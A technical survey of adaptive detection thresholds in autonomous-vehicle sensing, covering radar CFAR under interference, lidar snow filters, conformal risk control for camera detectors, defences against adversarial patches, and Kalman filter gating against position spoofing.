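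A second radar performed worse in a field test with up to 30 interferers. It lost a target at 180 metres once 12 interferers were on, and its maximum range eventually fell from 200 metres to 80. Signal quality dropped most sharply when the last ten were added, whose waveforms resembled the test radar's. Such matches occur by chance in traffic, and an attacker could use a jammer to create one deliberately.

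Longman and colleagues also compared a radar that used a fixed threshold with one that used cell-averaging CFAR. Under interference, the fixed-threshold radar produced a large number of false detections. The CFAR radar produced none of these but lost some of its weaker real detections. The two radars differed in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

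In their simulation of a six-lane motorway, the probability of detection fell below 20% in the worst cases as more vehicles carried radar. Medium traffic was worse than heavy traffic, because vehicles in heavy traffic blocked one another's signals. Only 23 of 334 vehicles had a clear line to the test radar in heavy traffic, compared with 33 of 143 in medium traffic. Random delays between transmissions barely helped. Assigning each radar its own slots in time and frequency worked best, but this requires the radars to cooperate, and a jammer would not.

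CFAR's steady false alarm rate can conceal the loss of range from the rest of the vehicle. An empty list of detections looks the same whether the road is clear for 200 metres or the radar can detect objects only within 80 metres. The noise estimate reveals the change, so the radar could pass it to the planner, which could slow the vehicle to suit the shorter range. An upper limit on the threshold would be another safeguard, but it would cause more false alarms.

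Even a precise estimate of the noise doesn't show what raised the background. *Fourth-Order Co-Channel Interference-Aware OFDM-ISAC Sensing in Cluttered Environments* (2026) makes this point about a simulated radar that averages 360 training cells. It adds a statistic based on the fourth power of the signal, which responds to the structure of another transmitter's waveform and needs only one threshold for all noise levels. The statistic would probably miss a jammer that sends steady random noise, because that signal lacks such structure.

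### Lidar filters that widen with distance

Falling snow and rain reflect laser pulses and create false points around a vehicle. In *IDSOR*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) put the maximum distance of these reflections at roughly 10 to 20 metres. Snowflakes tend to produce isolated points, whereas a wall or a car produces many close together, so the simplest filters delete points with too few neighbours.

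Radius outlier removal counts the neighbours within a fixed distance of each point and removes points that have too few. This fails far from the vehicle, because the laser beams spread apart and even a solid wall returns widely spaced points. Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information*, describe a test in which such a filter removed all the useful points beyond 18 metres.

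Dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR) makes the search radius grow with distance:

R = φ × α × r.

Here r is the horizontal distance to the point, α is the angle between neighbouring laser measurements in radians, and φ is a constant that engineers choose. The product α × r is the expected gap between points on a surface that faces the lidar. According to *Snow-CLOCs*, the filter enlarges this gap to allow for slanted surfaces, where the points lie farther apart. A minimum radius keeps the search area from becoming too small near the vehicle.

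Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar (2025) give α as 0.006134 for their lidar in *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications*. With φ set to 3 for illustration, the radius grows from 18 centimetres at 10 metres to 92 centimetres at 50 metres, while the expected gap between points grows from 6 to 31 centimetres. A filter with a fixed 18-centimetre radius would find no neighbours on a flat wall more than about 30 metres away and would delete the whole wall.

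Even with the larger radius, the filter removes some distant objects. Suppose the lidar's scan lines are one degree apart vertically and the filter keeps a point only if it has at least three neighbours. At 10 metres, a post 20 centimetres wide returns about three points per line, and the filter keeps them all. At 50 metres, the post returns at most one point per line, and the lines are 87 centimetres apart. Each point has at most two neighbours within the radius, one above and one below, so the filter deletes the post. It could also delete a thin person seen from the side for the same reason.

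### How much snow the filters remove, and what else

Two studies tested such filters on WADS, a set of lidar scans from snowy Michigan roads with hand-labelled snow points. Yan and Bengtsson compared DROR with three filters that use the average distance to a point's nearest neighbours. DSOR adapts its threshold to distance, while DDIOR and their own IDSOR also use reflection brightness, since snow tends to be dim. In *LIORNet*, Park and Shim (2026) tested DROR, their own neural network LIORNet, and D-LIOR, which updates a brightness threshold during the drive.

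The table converts their results into points per 10,000 snow points in the data.

| Filter | Tested by | Snow points removed | Real points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | Yan and Bengtsson | 8,700 | 1,300 |
| DSOR | Yan and Bengtsson | 9,300 | 1,900 |
| DDIOR | Yan and Bengtsson | 9,700 | 10,900 |
| IDSOR | Yan and Bengtsson | 9,300 | 900 |
| DROR | Park and Shim | 7,450 | 2,300 |
| D-LIOR | Park and Shim | 8,750 | 800 |
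| LIORNet | Park and Shim | 9,200 | 4,500 |

DROR's two rows differ because the results depend heavily on the settings and the choice of scans. Yan and Bengtsson used one sequence with only falling snow and tuned most of the filters to it. They ran DDIOR with its published settings, which probably partly explains its poor result.

Park and Shim argue that removing snow matters more than keeping every real point, because the main structures survive the filtering. This puts more weight on avoiding false alarms than on avoiding misses, the reverse of what most drivers would want when a pedestrian is ahead. The scores also count every point equally, even though losing four points could erase a distant pedestrian and losing 2,000 from a long wall may do no harm. A more useful test would count the pedestrians and vehicles that a detector misses after filtering.

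Thin objects are the clearest example so far of real objects that lidar noise filters remove. Yan and Bengtsson added simulated heavy rain to a lidar scan of a railway crossing in Sweden. The DSOR filter deleted the signal towers completely and DROR deleted parts of them, although both kept a vehicle and three pedestrians nearby. IDSOR largely preserved the towers. It is strictest with dim points close to the lidar, where rain and snow concentrate, and relies less on brightness farther away.

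Partly hidden objects are also at risk of being filtered out. *FlakeOut* (2022), a study of laser scans of sea ice, points out that DROR adjusts for distance but not for shadows or slopes, which also leave real surfaces with few points. On a street, the equivalent would be a child stepping out from behind a parked car with only a head and shoulder visible to the lidar.

Snow rarely shows up far from the lidar, so a filter can leave distant points alone. Park and Shim added a step that restores any point beyond 20 metres that LIORNet had marked as snow. By their figures, this cut the number of real points deleted per 10,000 snow points from about 10,700 to 4,500 and left only about 400 more snow points in place. The step does not restore points wrongly deleted from small objects within 20 metres.

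Processing speed and the choice of lidar also matter. In Park and Shim's tests, DROR took 3.5 seconds per scan, during which a car at 43 mph travels about 67 metres, while LIORNet took 23 milliseconds. When they applied the same settings to snow scans from South Korea, Sweden and Denmark, DROR deleted most of the valid points because its radius didn't match the new lidar. DROR adapts to distance, but it still needs calibration for each sensor.

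D-LIOR adapts to the snow by updating its brightness threshold from snow points it has recently detected. This helped on a second dataset, from Canada, where a filter with a fixed threshold deleted valid points. However, when the updated threshold didn't suit the next scan, D-LIOR left snow points in the scan.

### Could someone attack these filters?

Yan and Bengtsson, Park and Shim, and Afzalaghaeinaeini and colleagues tested their filters against snow, rain or dust, but not against an attacker, so their removal rates don't show that the filters are secure. A spoofed car made of closely spaced points would pass a neighbour test just as a real car does.

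DROR has the advantage that an attacker can't change its radius by feeding the lidar false points, because the radius depends only on distance and on constants that engineers set beforehand. The attacker could still add neighbouring points so that the filter keeps a false one, or block laser returns so that a real object looks isolated.

IDSOR calculates part of its threshold from the average spacing of points across the whole scan. False points could shift that average, but a scan can contain about 65,000 points, so an attacker would probably need thousands of false ones to make much difference. D-LIOR may be easier to influence because it learns only from the points it classifies as snow, which are far fewer. If an attacker could add false snow points that were slightly too bright, the brightness threshold might rise until the filter classified dark clothing as snow.

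## Adapting a camera detector's confidence threshold

A radar can estimate the noise around each echo and adjust its threshold to match, but a camera detector has no such measurement. Fog or darkness lowers the confidence scores of many real objects, so a detector using a threshold that worked in sunshine starts to miss them. Engineers can choose a threshold for each kind of weather in advance or have the system adjust it in response to errors during the drive.

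### A threshold with a miss budget

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from a budget for misses, α, such as 20% of the objects in an average image. Engineers take n labelled images, called calibration images, and record the fraction of objects that the detector misses in each one at different thresholds. If R(τ) is the average of those fractions at threshold τ, they choose the highest τ for which

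n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Any lower threshold would also meet the budget but would let in more false alarms.

With 100 calibration images and a 20% budget, the measured miss rate can be at most (0.2 × 101 − 1)/100, or 19.2%. This limit is 0.8 points below the budget because the formula adds one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything. With 1,000 images the limit rises to 19.92%, and with only ten it falls to 12%. Small budgets need a lot of data. A 1% budget requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the detector can't miss any objects.

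Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that this rule keeps the expected miss fraction on the next image within the budget. Suppose the engineers had the next image and chose the highest threshold that kept the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images within the budget. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss fraction is that average. The formula's threshold can't be higher than this one, because the formula assumes the highest possible miss fraction for the new image. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed objects, so the expected miss fraction stays within the budget.

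The rule also keeps the expected miss fraction close to the budget. For scores that vary continuously, the gap is at most 2/(n + 1), so with a 20% budget and 100 calibration images, the expected miss fraction is between 18% and 20%. However, the guarantee covers the average over many sets of calibration images, and the miss rate for a single set can exceed the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on medical images of gut polyps with a 10% budget and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, which means many splits exceeded 10%.

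The proof also requires an error that never rises as the threshold falls. The miss fraction meets this requirement, but the weighted total of misses and false alarms doesn't, because a very low threshold produces a great many false alarms. Without this property, the expected error can exceed the chosen limit by almost any amount. One fix is to replace the error at each threshold with the largest error at that threshold or any lower one. For a weighted total, this would give every threshold an error at least as large as the one at the lowest threshold, which makes the result nearly useless. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that corrects the average error instead of each image's error, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very many calibration images.

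### What separate thresholds for each weather achieve

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal applied the method to bad weather in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (November 2026). They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it. As a check, they first reproduced SeqCRC, an earlier method whose first step sets a threshold by conformal risk control. On 2,500 test images, their version of that step kept 11.53 boxes per image, close to the published 11.71.

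They then set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, with a miss budget of 20%. The test images came from DAWN, which shows traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes by day and night.

| Images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each weather | Same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | All weathers pooled | 25.1% | Not reported |
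| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | Same night conditions | Within 20% | 43–117 |

The pooled threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the failure wasn't due to one unlucky split. Separate thresholds fixed both problems, but at night they produced 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to act on directly. At ten frames a second, that would be more than 1,000 false alarms a second, and a tracker would have to discard almost all of them.

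The detector's own limits explain much of the high number of false boxes. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box with a score of even 0.001, so no usable threshold could recover them or meet a 10% miss budget. A 20% budget leaves only two to nine percentage points for misses among the remaining objects. To stay within it, the vehicle has to keep boxes with very low scores, most of which are false.

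A miss budget also implies how many false alarms the engineers will accept to avoid one miss (λ), even though nobody chose that number. If lowering the threshold at night to meet the budget finds one more object but adds 50 false boxes, λ is 50.

### Weather thresholds once errors have a price

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal therefore let the user choose λ. Using 21,831 labelled frames from BDD100K, they found the single threshold with the lowest total cost for each value of λ. Compared with this threshold, separate thresholds for each kind of weather lowered the total cost by at most 2% and sometimes raised it by up to 3%.

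This is consistent with the large effect of weather-specific thresholds in the table, because those thresholds were chosen to hold the miss rate constant. That requires a lower threshold whenever objects become harder to see, however many false alarms that adds. Under the keep rule derived earlier, the best threshold depends only on how likely a box with a given score is to be real. If fog lowers a car's score from 0.6 to 0.1, where most boxes are false, keeping the car means keeping those false boxes too. Unless λ is high, that isn't worth doing, so the best threshold hardly moves even though the detector misses more.

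In the earlier raw-sensor example, adjusting the threshold to the noise level reduced the penalty for errors by about two fifths compared with the best fixed threshold. A network's score has already been trained to reflect the chance that an object is real, so a weather-specific threshold probably has less to correct.

Fog may be an exception. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal also trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real. At λ = 10, the keep rule accepts boxes with an estimated probability of at least 9.1%. Among DAWN fog boxes rated close to that value, 17% were real, so the rule dropped some fog boxes worth keeping.

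Their second model assigns each box a probability based on 68 features, such as its size, its overlap with stronger boxes and the detector's scores for other classes. On BDD100K, these probabilities were off by only 0.11 points on average. Adding features from inside the detector cut the cost by 2.8% compared with using only the boxes' scores and surroundings. The researchers also tried to predict the best threshold for each frame from its pixels, its pattern of scores and the detector's image features, but every attempt failed tests they had set in advance. A rule that picked each frame's threshold with hindsight would do better, but they attribute 87% to 91% of its advantage to chance.

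Common tuning methods imply a value of λ, the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects reported. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal calculate that this amounts to a λ of about 1.8, so a missed pedestrian counts as less than two false alarms. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, tuned thresholds this way for a network that predicts driving actions and the reasons for them. All four of their F1 scores stayed within one point of their peaks for any threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. This suggests that the exact threshold within that range matters little under F1's weighting, but not necessarily under a different one.

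In the weather study, the researchers plan to apply conformal risk control to λ itself, so that the vehicle would use the higher of the user's λ and the smallest value that meets the miss budget. They have not yet tested this combination or reported how much their per-box rule saves compared with a single threshold in the full evaluation.

### When the vehicle gets the weather wrong

A vehicle has to recognise the weather before it can switch thresholds. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal tried to do this from the camera images alone, but their estimators failed to distinguish fog, the condition in which the pooled threshold had exceeded its budget, from other conditions. Another sensor might do better. For example, a sudden increase in the number of points a lidar filter removes near the vehicle would be a sign of snow or heavy rain.

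Mistaken labels do the most damage in rare conditions. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, studied classifiers whose error guarantees apply separately to groups of inputs, when a second model has to guess which group an input belongs to. With an error budget α, the guaranteed limit on errors in a group rises by as much as

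(1 + α) × (share of inputs with the wrong group) / (share of inputs in the group).

Suppose a similar bound applied to weather labels, and 2% of the labels were wrong. A 20% budget would loosen to 24.8% if fog made up half of all images, and to 68% if fog made up only 5%. These are worst cases, but engineers also have few calibration images for rare kinds of weather.

Even when the label is correct, the next frame isn't a random draw from the calibration set, because one fog bank differs from another and consecutive frames look almost alike. The vehicle's own caution can also change the scenes it meets. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied vehicles that set a safety distance based on their past errors in predicting other vehicles' movements. Other vehicles react differently to the new distance, so the data used to calculate it no longer apply. Binny and Dixit therefore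 collect new data under the new behaviour and recalibrate, repeating until the distance settles. They tested this method on simulated trajectories, but a camera threshold that makes a car brake more often could cause the same problem.

### Learning from errors during the drive

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed calibration with a running correction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for predictions in general. In a camera detector, it could work like this. The software keeps a working error level, αₜ, and sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of the real objects in its calibration data scored below it. After each new object it updates the level:

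αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the detector missed the object and 0 if it found it. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.004 and a success raises it by 0.001, so one miss cancels four successes. Lowering the working level also lowers the threshold. The offline search for a false alarm rate described earlier works on the same principle, except that its steps shrink until the threshold settles. In this method the step size stays fixed so that the threshold can keep following changes.

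The long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the sequence of objects, even if an opponent chose it. The proof relies on the fact that αₜ can't wander far. Once it falls below 0, the threshold accepts everything, misses become impossible and the level rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the threshold rejects everything and the level falls. Each update moves the level in proportion to the gap between the target and the latest error, so if the level stays within fixed limits, the sum of those gaps must stay within limits too. After T updates, the difference between the actual and target miss rates is at most

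(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level.

For a starting level of 0.2 and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 161/T, where T is the number of objects. After 1,000 objects, the miss rate could still be 16 percentage points from the target, so the guarantee is weak. After 10,000 objects, the miss rate must lie between 18.4% and 21.6%.

The proof assumes that accepting every box prevents all misses, but this can fail for a camera detector because it may produce no box for an object. In the weather study, 11% to 18% of objects had no box. If that share rose above 20% in thick fog, the threshold would fall to its lowest setting and the miss rate would still exceed the target.

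Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock price volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. A version that never adapted failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near its target. A stock forecaster learns the right answer the next day, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian usually gets no such correction, because the miss goes unnoticed unless it ends in a collision or another sensor reveals it.

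Partial feedback can leave the true miss rate above the target. Suppose lidar reveals half of the camera's misses and the software counts the rest as successes. The update then drives the recorded miss rate to 20%, so the true miss rate settles at 40%. If the vehicle never learned of any miss, every update would raise the threshold until the detector rejected everything. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) treats wrong feedback as a general problem for these methods, whether it comes from noise, communication errors or deliberate manipulation.

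Researchers have begun to develop methods that don't need complete feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses data from an adversary when the right answer is revealed only if it was among the predicted ones. A vehicle faces a similar problem when it can check the objects it reported but not the ones it missed. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) needs no feedback on the predictions it uses, but it requires the true label with a fixed probability at each step. People could label a random sample of frames after a drive, which would help with the next drive but come too late to adjust the threshold during the current one.

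False alarms are easier to track than misses. If each box has an accurate probability p of containing a real object, the sum of 1 − p over the boxes the vehicle keeps is the expected number of false alarms, which can be calculated without labels. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal include this estimate in their design. It could show that a threshold has become too permissive, but it can't measure how many objects never got a box.

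The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate, so misses can cluster. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee because it holds only over the whole stream of data. In the example above, the working level starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.004 with each miss, so the detector can miss about 50 times in a row before the threshold accepts everything. With one update per frame at ten frames a second, that takes five seconds, during which a car at 43 mph travels about 96 metres. A pedestrian could go undetected for that whole distance without breaking the long-run guarantee.

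If the step size were ten times as large, the longest run of misses from that starting level would shorten to about five, or half a second. But a single miss would then lower the working level from 20% to 16%, and the threshold would swing up and down even in steady conditions.

### Patches that hide people

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker designs to change a detector's output. On a shirt or a road sign, it can lower the score of the object underneath to below the threshold. A lower threshold should therefore make this kind of attack harder.

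Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect in October 2026. They designed a separate patch for each of 11 models with full knowledge of the model, and placed it over the middle of a person in each of 331 test images. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, which excluded failures that any covering would have caused. An attack succeeded if no box matched the person with the patch in place.

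Six of the models were detectors with an adjustable threshold. Three of these detect objects from a fixed list, and Liang and colleagues tested them at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, with a default of 0.5. The other three (YOLO-World and the two GDINO models) detect objects described in words, and their thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, with a default of 0.3.

| Detector | Attack success at 0.1 | At the default | At the highest threshold |
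|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% | 23.1% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Attack success rose with the threshold for every detector, but by very different amounts. For GDINO-Base, lowering the threshold to 0.1 would stop nearly all the attacks that work at the default. Two thirds of the attacks on YOLO11s would still succeed at 0.1, because the patch has pushed the person's score almost to zero.

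Part of the gain at low thresholds may come from chance matches, because a low threshold produces more boxes and any person box that overlaps the person enough counts as a detection. Liang and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the lower thresholds caused, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain outweighs them. They added the patches to the images digitally and never photographed a printed one.

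Some newer models have no threshold to lower. When asked in writing to find a person, vision-language models can reply with the coordinates of a box, often without a confidence score. One of these, Qwen3-VL-2B, always produced a box in the main tests, but successful attacks put it in the wrong place. On street images from Waymo's vehicles, the box was misplaced in 39.7% of the cases counted. A planner would have no sign that anything was wrong, whereas a box that suddenly disappears can at least raise suspicion.

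### Choosing the direction

A lower threshold also accepts more fake objects. For example, a fake pedestrian that scores 0.3 fails a threshold of 0.5 but passes one of 0.1. A vehicle would therefore need to identify the kind of attack before changing its threshold in response.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could supply this information. It compares overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments, then classifies them as normal driving or one of three attacks: sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image, ghost objects added to the digital image, or electromagnetic interference that creates coloured strips. A vehicle might respond to mild blur by lowering its threshold and to ghost objects by raising it. Sahu and colleagues instead suggest switching to a backup controller or stopping safely, and leave the response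 to future work.

Any response would have to be quick. In one simulation, blurring every frame cut a driving system's score on a test route from 100 out of 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, cut it to 36.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 from normal driving. With no false alarms in 1,780 samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is about 0.17%, which would still allow about 120 false alarms an hour at the simulator's 20 frames a second. The test attacks were of the same three kinds as the training attacks. The researchers also tried a general method that looks for unusual images without learning specific attacks. It partly separated the blurred images from normal ones but couldn't distinguish the other two kinds. They assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector.

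### Lowering the threshold for disputed boxes

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) lowers the threshold only for boxes that appear to have been attacked. It starts from an ordinary detector, YOLO-small. For each frame, a second network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, creating slightly different versions of it. Each version also receives the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. The original detector stays fixed, but the system runs these temporary versions alongside it, so it does more than adjust a threshold.

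A patch designed for one detector won't fool every copy equally. Some copies give a hidden stop sign a high score and others a low one, but their scores for ordinary false alarms tend to be similar. AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, uses this difference. It creates ten copies and accepts any of their boxes that score 0.5 or more. It accepts a box scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 only if the box is among the ten in the image for which the copies' scores differ most. It then combines the accepted boxes with those of the original detector.

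This selection avoids most of the loss of precision that a lower threshold causes. When Wu and colleagues kept every box that any copy reported, a patch on a stop sign succeeded 19.5% of the time instead of 72.8%, but the detector's average precision on normal images fell from 0.562 to 0.424. AdROD-I kept the attack's success rate at 19.5% and brought average precision back up to 0.541, partly by merging the results with the original detector's.

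Running ten copies takes about 13 times as long as running the detector alone, which limits a typical vehicle computer to 5.4 frames a second. AdROD-II saves time by creating copies only after an object vanishes suddenly, instead of shrinking into the distance or passing gradually out of view. It tracks each object with a Kalman filter. If a vanished object stays missing for three frames, the system creates copies one at a time until one finds the object near its predicted position. AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames a second in normal driving and averages 13.9 under attack.

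In a test with a printed patch on a real stop sign, the undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between eight and four metres away. Averaged over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. The defence did less well in recordings from an independent security challenge, where the camera's wider view made the sign appear smaller. In those recordings, two versions of the patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in 72% and 76% of frames, from AdROD-I in 22% and 31%, and from AdROD-II in about 34% for both. A vehicle can still stop if its detector misses the sign in a third of frames, because it has many chances to detect it. In simulated approaches to a patched stop sign, neither AdROD-I nor AdROD-II missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally did, because it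 had too few frames to track the sign and detect its loss.

Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD-I against adaptive attackers who knew everything about it except the random numbers it would draw. These attackers designed patches against copies of AdROD-I that they sampled themselves. Their best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one designed without knowledge of the defence. Patches also designed to make the copies agree were less successful, because the two aims conflicted.

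This is good evidence, but one result suggests that a better attack may exist. Patches designed against ten sample copies did worse than patches designed against two, even though more samples should give the attacker a more accurate picture of the defence. Wu and colleagues explain that hiding an object from more copies is harder. An attacker with more time or a better search method might manage it.

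The researchers didn't run the same tests on AdROD-II's trigger. They note that if the patch already works when the sign first comes into view, the system never starts a track, so it can't lose one and set off the trigger. They suggest running the copies at regular intervals as a fallback. Neither version defends against fake objects. The copies mostly add boxes to the original detector's output, so a fake pedestrian that the original detects will usually remain.

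## Adapting the noise settings and the gate of a position filter

A position filter predicts each measurement before it arrives, so every measurement provides a partial check, whereas a camera detector seldom gets any sign that it has missed an object. A large residual (the difference between the measurement and the prediction) can result from a bad measurement, a bad prediction or an attack, and the right change to the filter's settings depends on the cause.

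### How a Kalman filter weighs a measurement

Take a vehicle's position along a single line. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of that position together with P, the variance of the estimate's error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so P = 0.04 m² means a typical error of 0.2 metres. The filter also has two noise settings. R is the variance of the measurement noise. Q, the process noise, is the variance that builds up between measurements because the motion sensors and the model of the vehicle are imperfect. For each measurement, the filter goes through four steps:

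1. It predicts the new position from the vehicle's motion and adds Q to P.
2. It subtracts the predicted position from the measured one to get the residual, r.
3. It calculates the gain, K = P/(P + R).
4. It moves the estimate by K × r and reduces P to (1 − K) × P.

When P is large compared with R, the gain is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. As R grows, the estimate stays closer to the prediction. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) applies the same equations in matrix form to a car that combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

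The gate comes between the second and third steps. If the settings are right, the residual has variance P + R, because the errors in the prediction and the measurement both contribute to it. The gate accepts the measurement if

r² / (P + R) ≤ 3.841.

The limit comes from the chi-squared distribution. The square of a standard normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.841, so a gate with that limit rejects 5% of genuine measurements. With one satellite fix a second, it rejects a genuine fix every 20 seconds on average. For a position in three dimensions, the limit that rejects 5% is 7.815. According to ROS Index, Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a gate of this kind to decide which position inputs to use.

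### Two ways to widen the gate

In one dimension, the gate accepts residuals of up to 1.96 × √(P + R). Multiplying this by the gain gives the farthest that one accepted measurement can move the estimate:

1.96 × P / √(P + R).

The table shows how both quantities change when R or P rises. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real vehicle.

| Change | P (m²) | R (m²) | Gate | Gain | Largest movement |
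|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.59 m | 0.44 | 0.26 m |
| R raised | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.37 m | 0.08 | 0.11 m |
| P raised | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1.26 m | 0.88 | 1.10 m |

Both changes more than double the width of the gate, but raising R cuts the largest movement by more than half, while raising P quadruples it. So which setting adapts matters more than how wide the gate becomes. A filter that responds to noisy satellite signals by raising R accepts more of them but gives each one less weight.

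P also grows whenever the filter misses or rejects a measurement. In the first row, Q has to be about 0.018 for P to stay at 0.04 from one measurement to the next. If false fixes keep arriving 1.25 metres from the predicted position and the vehicle has no other source of position, the gate rejects the first 18. By then P has grown to 0.36 and the gate to 1.26 metres, so the filter accepts the nineteenth and moves its estimate by 1.10 metres. Real filters usually combine several sources, but *Drift with Devil* (2020) describes how an attacker can still take over the fused position when the filter's confidence in the other sources is low.

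Raising R also protects less over time than the table implies. With R at 0.45, each measurement reduces P by less than before, so P starts to climb. It settles when the reduction at each update equals the Q added before the next one:

P² / (P + R) = Q.

Substituting this into the formula for the largest movement gives 1.96 × √Q, with no R in it. In the example, the largest movement falls from 0.26 to 0.11 metres when R increases, rises to 0.23 metres by the sixth measurement, and eventually returns to 0.26 metres.

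The higher R still helps against weaker attacks. Once P has settled, a false fix half a metre from the prediction moves the estimate by 0.09 metres, compared with 0.22 metres at the lower R. To move the estimate by the full 0.26 metres, the attacker now needs a false fix 1.45 metres from the prediction. But only a limit on Q can permanently limit the largest movement.

### Estimating the noise from recent residuals

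An adaptive filter estimates R, Q or both from its own residuals. Versano and Klein (2026), in *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation*, set out the usual method. The filter averages the squared residuals over a sliding window to get C. In one dimension, the new settings are

R = C − P and Q = K² × C.

The first equation follows because residuals should have variance P + R. The second comes from the filter's corrections. Each correction is K × r, so its average square is K² × C, which the method treats as the error that built up since the last measurement.

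Suppose the average squared residual rises from 0.09 to 0.49. If the designers chose the equation that adjusts the measurement noise, R becomes 0.45, as in the second row of the table. If they chose the one that adjusts the prediction noise, Q grows from 0.018 to 0.097, and the largest movement eventually settles at 0.61 metres instead of 0.26. The same residuals can therefore make the vehicle harder or easier to mislead, depending on the equation.

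The equation for R can also give a negative value, which is impossible for a variance. This happens when C is smaller than P. With the starting values in the table and a window of ten residuals, it happens about 7% of the time even when nothing is wrong.

Akhlaghi, Zhou and Huang (2017) avoid this in *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation* by squaring the difference that remains after the update and adding an uncertainty term instead of subtracting one. They replace the window with a forgetting factor of 0.3, so each new R is 0.3 times the old value plus 0.7 times the latest estimate. A larger factor makes R steadier but slower to follow a change. Their formula adds P from before the update, although in one dimension the correct term is the smaller P from after it. With the starting values above, their formula would estimate R at 0.068 on average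 instead of 0.05.

Residuals don't always contain enough information to tell Q from R. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) proves that position measurements alone can't determine an unrestricted Q, even when R is known. This is fairly harmless, because the competing values of Q in the proof lead to the same gain and residuals. More worryingly, *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) shows that when an unknown input also acts on the system, a standard estimation method can't determine Q and R uniquely, even if one of them is already known. An attack is also an unknown input, so when a filter is under attack, there may be no reliable way to tell which setting to change.

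### Why accuracy is a poor guide to security

Akhlaghi and colleagues developed their method for generators in a power grid, but first tested it on a simulated vehicle moving in a straight line, for which they knew the true Q and R. They multiplied each setting by factors from 0.01 to 100. With the true values, a filter with fixed settings had a mean squared position error of 0.051. With Q 100 times too small and R 100 times too large, its error rose to 41.4 because it gave almost no weight to its measurements. The adaptive filter, started with the same wrong settings, had an error of 0.17. Started with the true values, it had an error of 0.072, slightly worse than that of the fixed filter.

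The opposite mistake, with Q 100 times too large and R 100 times too small, gave the fixed filter a much smaller error of 0.099. Engineers who judge a filter by its accuracy in normal driving therefore have good reason to err towards a large Q, but that setting also lets an attacker move the estimate farthest.

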